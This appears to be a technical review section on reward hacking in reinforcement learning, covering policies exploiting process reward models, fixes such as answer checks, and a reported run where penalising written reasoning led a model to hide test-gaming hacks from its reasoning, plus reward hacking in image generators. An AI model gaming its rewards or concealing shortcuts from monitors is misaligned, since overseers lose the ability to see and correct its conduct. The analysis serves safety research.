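To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM, the team reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing their mathematical content. The average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The team attributes the lost part to style:

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%.

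This calculation assumes that rewording would not have lowered the untrained policy's scores. The earlier edits support that assumption for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, but this run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one. If rewording alone lowered any solution's score by 0.05, the share due to style would fall to 30%.

The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues call it the "content component" because it survives rewording, but so would any score gained from a longer chain of wrong steps. Accuracy was so low throughout training that most of this component probably did not come from better reasoning.

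### Whether the policy could have learned at all

AIME problems are very hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so this policy might have failed under any reward. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means solving about one of them.

A reward for correct answers would also have given the policy little to learn from. Suppose it solves a problem 3% of the time and writes solutions in groups of 16. All 16 will be wrong in 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶). GRPO then gives every solution in the group the same credit, so the policy learns nothing from it. At a success rate of 1%, this happens in 85% of groups.

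Tiwari and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the flat accuracy is weak evidence that PRM rewards kept the policy from learning mathematics. A second run with an answer check, or with easier problems, would have helped separate the two explanations. The high scores are stronger evidence that the PRM was unreliable, because a reliable scorer should give low scores to a policy that cannot solve the problems. The collapse to a single sentence is also hard to explain by the policy's size, since a larger policy could earn the same maximum score by writing that sentence.

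Larger policies have improved with PRM rewards, at least for a while. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained only on the minimum step score improved by almost ten points before it began giving empty replies. These results suggest that PRM scores can help train a capable policy but are unsafe as the only reward in a long training run.

### Adding a check of the answer

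Rewarding right final answers discourages empty replies, but only if the policy has a reasonable chance of being right. For example, the reward could be 0.2 times the lowest step score, plus 0.8 for a right answer.

| Reply | Lowest step score | Chance of a right answer | Reward from steps alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless sentence | 1.0 | 0% | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Attempt by a strong policy | 0.8 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.56 |
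| Attempt by a weak policy | 0.6 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.14 |

With step scores alone, the harmless sentence earns more reward than either policy's attempt. With the combined reward, the strong policy's attempt earns more than the harmless sentence, but the weak policy's attempt still earns less unless the step scores have a weight below 7%. A developer could instead give no reward to any reply without an answer, which would work for both policies and would not require knowing the right answer.

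#### PRIME and TANGO

PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) trains a PRM using only the outcomes of finished solutions, so it needs no step labels. TANGO (Zha et al., 2025) trains a scorer and a policy together. Both methods need the correct answers to their training problems.

If the policy starts writing harmless sentences instead of solutions, a fixed PRM would continue to reward them. A scorer trained alongside the policy can learn to give them lower scores, because the answer check marks them as failures.

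The table compares the accuracy that Rahman and colleagues reported for several 7-billion-parameter policies. The last column is the average of the five benchmarks shown.

| Reward | True answers used as reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 79.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 52.5% | 34.7% | 34.6% |
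| Answer check only | yes | 83.7% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 59.1% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| PRIME | yes | 78.2% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% | 40.3% | 44.4% |
| TANGO | yes | 82.4% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 70.0% | 45.3% | 49.5% |
| ScalePRM's final verdict | no | 85.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 66.3% | 42.7% | 48.9% |

TANGO has the highest average, and PRIME's average is slightly below that of the answer check alone. The PRIME and TANGO figures come from their own papers, so differences in training data and set-up may affect the results as much as the step scores do. The AIME and AMC23 sets are also small.

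The comparison between the answer check and ScalePRM is fairer because Rahman and colleagues ran both. ScalePRM did better, even though it did not use the true answers. Only its verdict on the whole solution counted towards the reward, so the result supports checking each step to reach a better final judgement. It does not show that each step needs its own reward.

Rahman and colleagues also trained the policy on random rewards, and its average accuracy on MATH500 and the two AIME sets stayed at about 30%. Accuracy reached 41% with ScalePRM's verdicts, so the policy must have learned from their content.

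#### What kept training stable

ScalePRM's main protection was its format rules. They would have given zero to the single sentence that Qwen's PRM scored highly, because that sentence contains no boxed answer. The training conditions were also easier than in Tiwari and colleagues' test. The policy had already trained on worked solutions to 113,000 problems, and it then trained on 17,000 more problems rather than on AIME 2024 alone.

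ScalePRM's scorer had 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the policy. A large scorer is not enough by itself to prevent exploitation, since Qwen's PRM was more than four times the size of the policy that exploited it.

Training also seems to work better when the scorer explains its judgments. A version of ScalePRM that judged steps without explaining them was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench, scoring 67.5 against 65.7. But training with it led to a lower average accuracy across six benchmarks, 44.1% compared with 47.4% for the version that gave explanations. Liu and colleagues likewise warn that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not match its usefulness in reinforcement learning. A policy in training can produce new solutions that aren't in the benchmark and that the scorer judges badly.

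Agreement among the policy's own answers was a poor substitute for an outside check. Rahman and colleagues rewarded the most common answer in each group of 16. At first this worked about as well as using the true answers, but training collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Even true answers do not guarantee stability, since Cheng and colleagues' run with extra weight on PRM scores collapsed despite them.

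### Penalising written reasoning

A developer can also score the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to this reasoning. An example of reward hacking is writing a program that prints the expected test results without solving the problem.

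Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

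If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in hacking-related words therefore greatly overstates the fall in mentioned hacks. The model may have used fewer of these words each time it mentioned a hack, or used them less often when it was not hacking.

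To see why a penalty can have this effect, suppose a shortcut earns 1 for its result, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty for discussing a shortcut is 0.8.

| Behaviour | Reward for the result | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut discussed in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the penalty, a shortcut that the model mentions earns less than an honest attempt, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. Doubling the penalty would not change that. The penalty could reduce hacking if the model had to write out its plan to carry out the shortcut, because it could not then hide the plan. But many shortcuts are simple enough to carry out without a written plan. Lowering the reward for the shortcut itself would remove the incentive whether or not the model needs a written plan,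 if the checker can detect the shortcut.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, because policies often find more shortcuts as training continues, whether or not their reasoning is penalised.

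The change also makes hacking harder to monitor. About 89% of hacks were mentioned in the reasoning at the start, but only 64% at the end. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training on a PRM carries a similar risk when the PRM scores a description of the work rather than the work itself. An agent's policy can change its written reasoning and still take the same action. A mathematical proof is different because the written steps are the work, so correcting them improves the proof. Scoring an agent's actions and their results makes it harder for the policy to raise its score by changing the wording alone.

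### Shortcuts in image training

Image generators can also exploit rewards during denoising. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that the usual practice of giving every denoising step the finished picture's score encourages shortcuts, such as producing nearly identical pictures, repeating structures and exaggerating small details.

To measure the problem, the team trained generators to raise an aesthetic score and compared them on other measures once they had reached the same aesthetic score. This is a useful test for reward hacking because a generator that has only learned what raises the aesthetic score should do worse on the other measures.

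Their own method, Stage-Guided Per-step Optimization (SGPO), did better than the others on fidelity, diversity and richness. It divides denoising into three stages:

1. In the early stage, the generator earns a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
2. In the middle stage, it earns the finished picture's score, plus a bonus for exploring different results.
3. In the late stage, training favours stable convergence, which discourages exaggerated detail.

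Yan and colleagues report average gains of about 27% in reward scores and 8.5% in diversity. They also claim that copying the final score to every step is the root cause of reward hacking. Their comparison does not establish this, because SGPO also adds an exploration bonus and limits late changes, and either could preserve variety. Changing how training divides credit among the steps also does not stop a reward model from giving higher scores to anime-style pictures if it already does so.

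The early reward could also introduce its own shortcut, because it is proportional to ‖x_t − x_T‖², the squared distance between the current state and the starting noise x_T, and a larger distance may not mean a better picture. The guarantee for shaping does not apply because the reward is not a difference of potentials.

SGPO also treats early steps very differently from the method of Savani and colleagues, which gives them the most credit because the preview improves most there. Yan and colleagues leave the picture's score out when training these steps because they consider its connection to them too weak. Leaving it out may avoid learning from noise, but it also gives up direct control over the steps that largely decide the layout. That loss would probably matter most for prompts that specify the number or position of objects.
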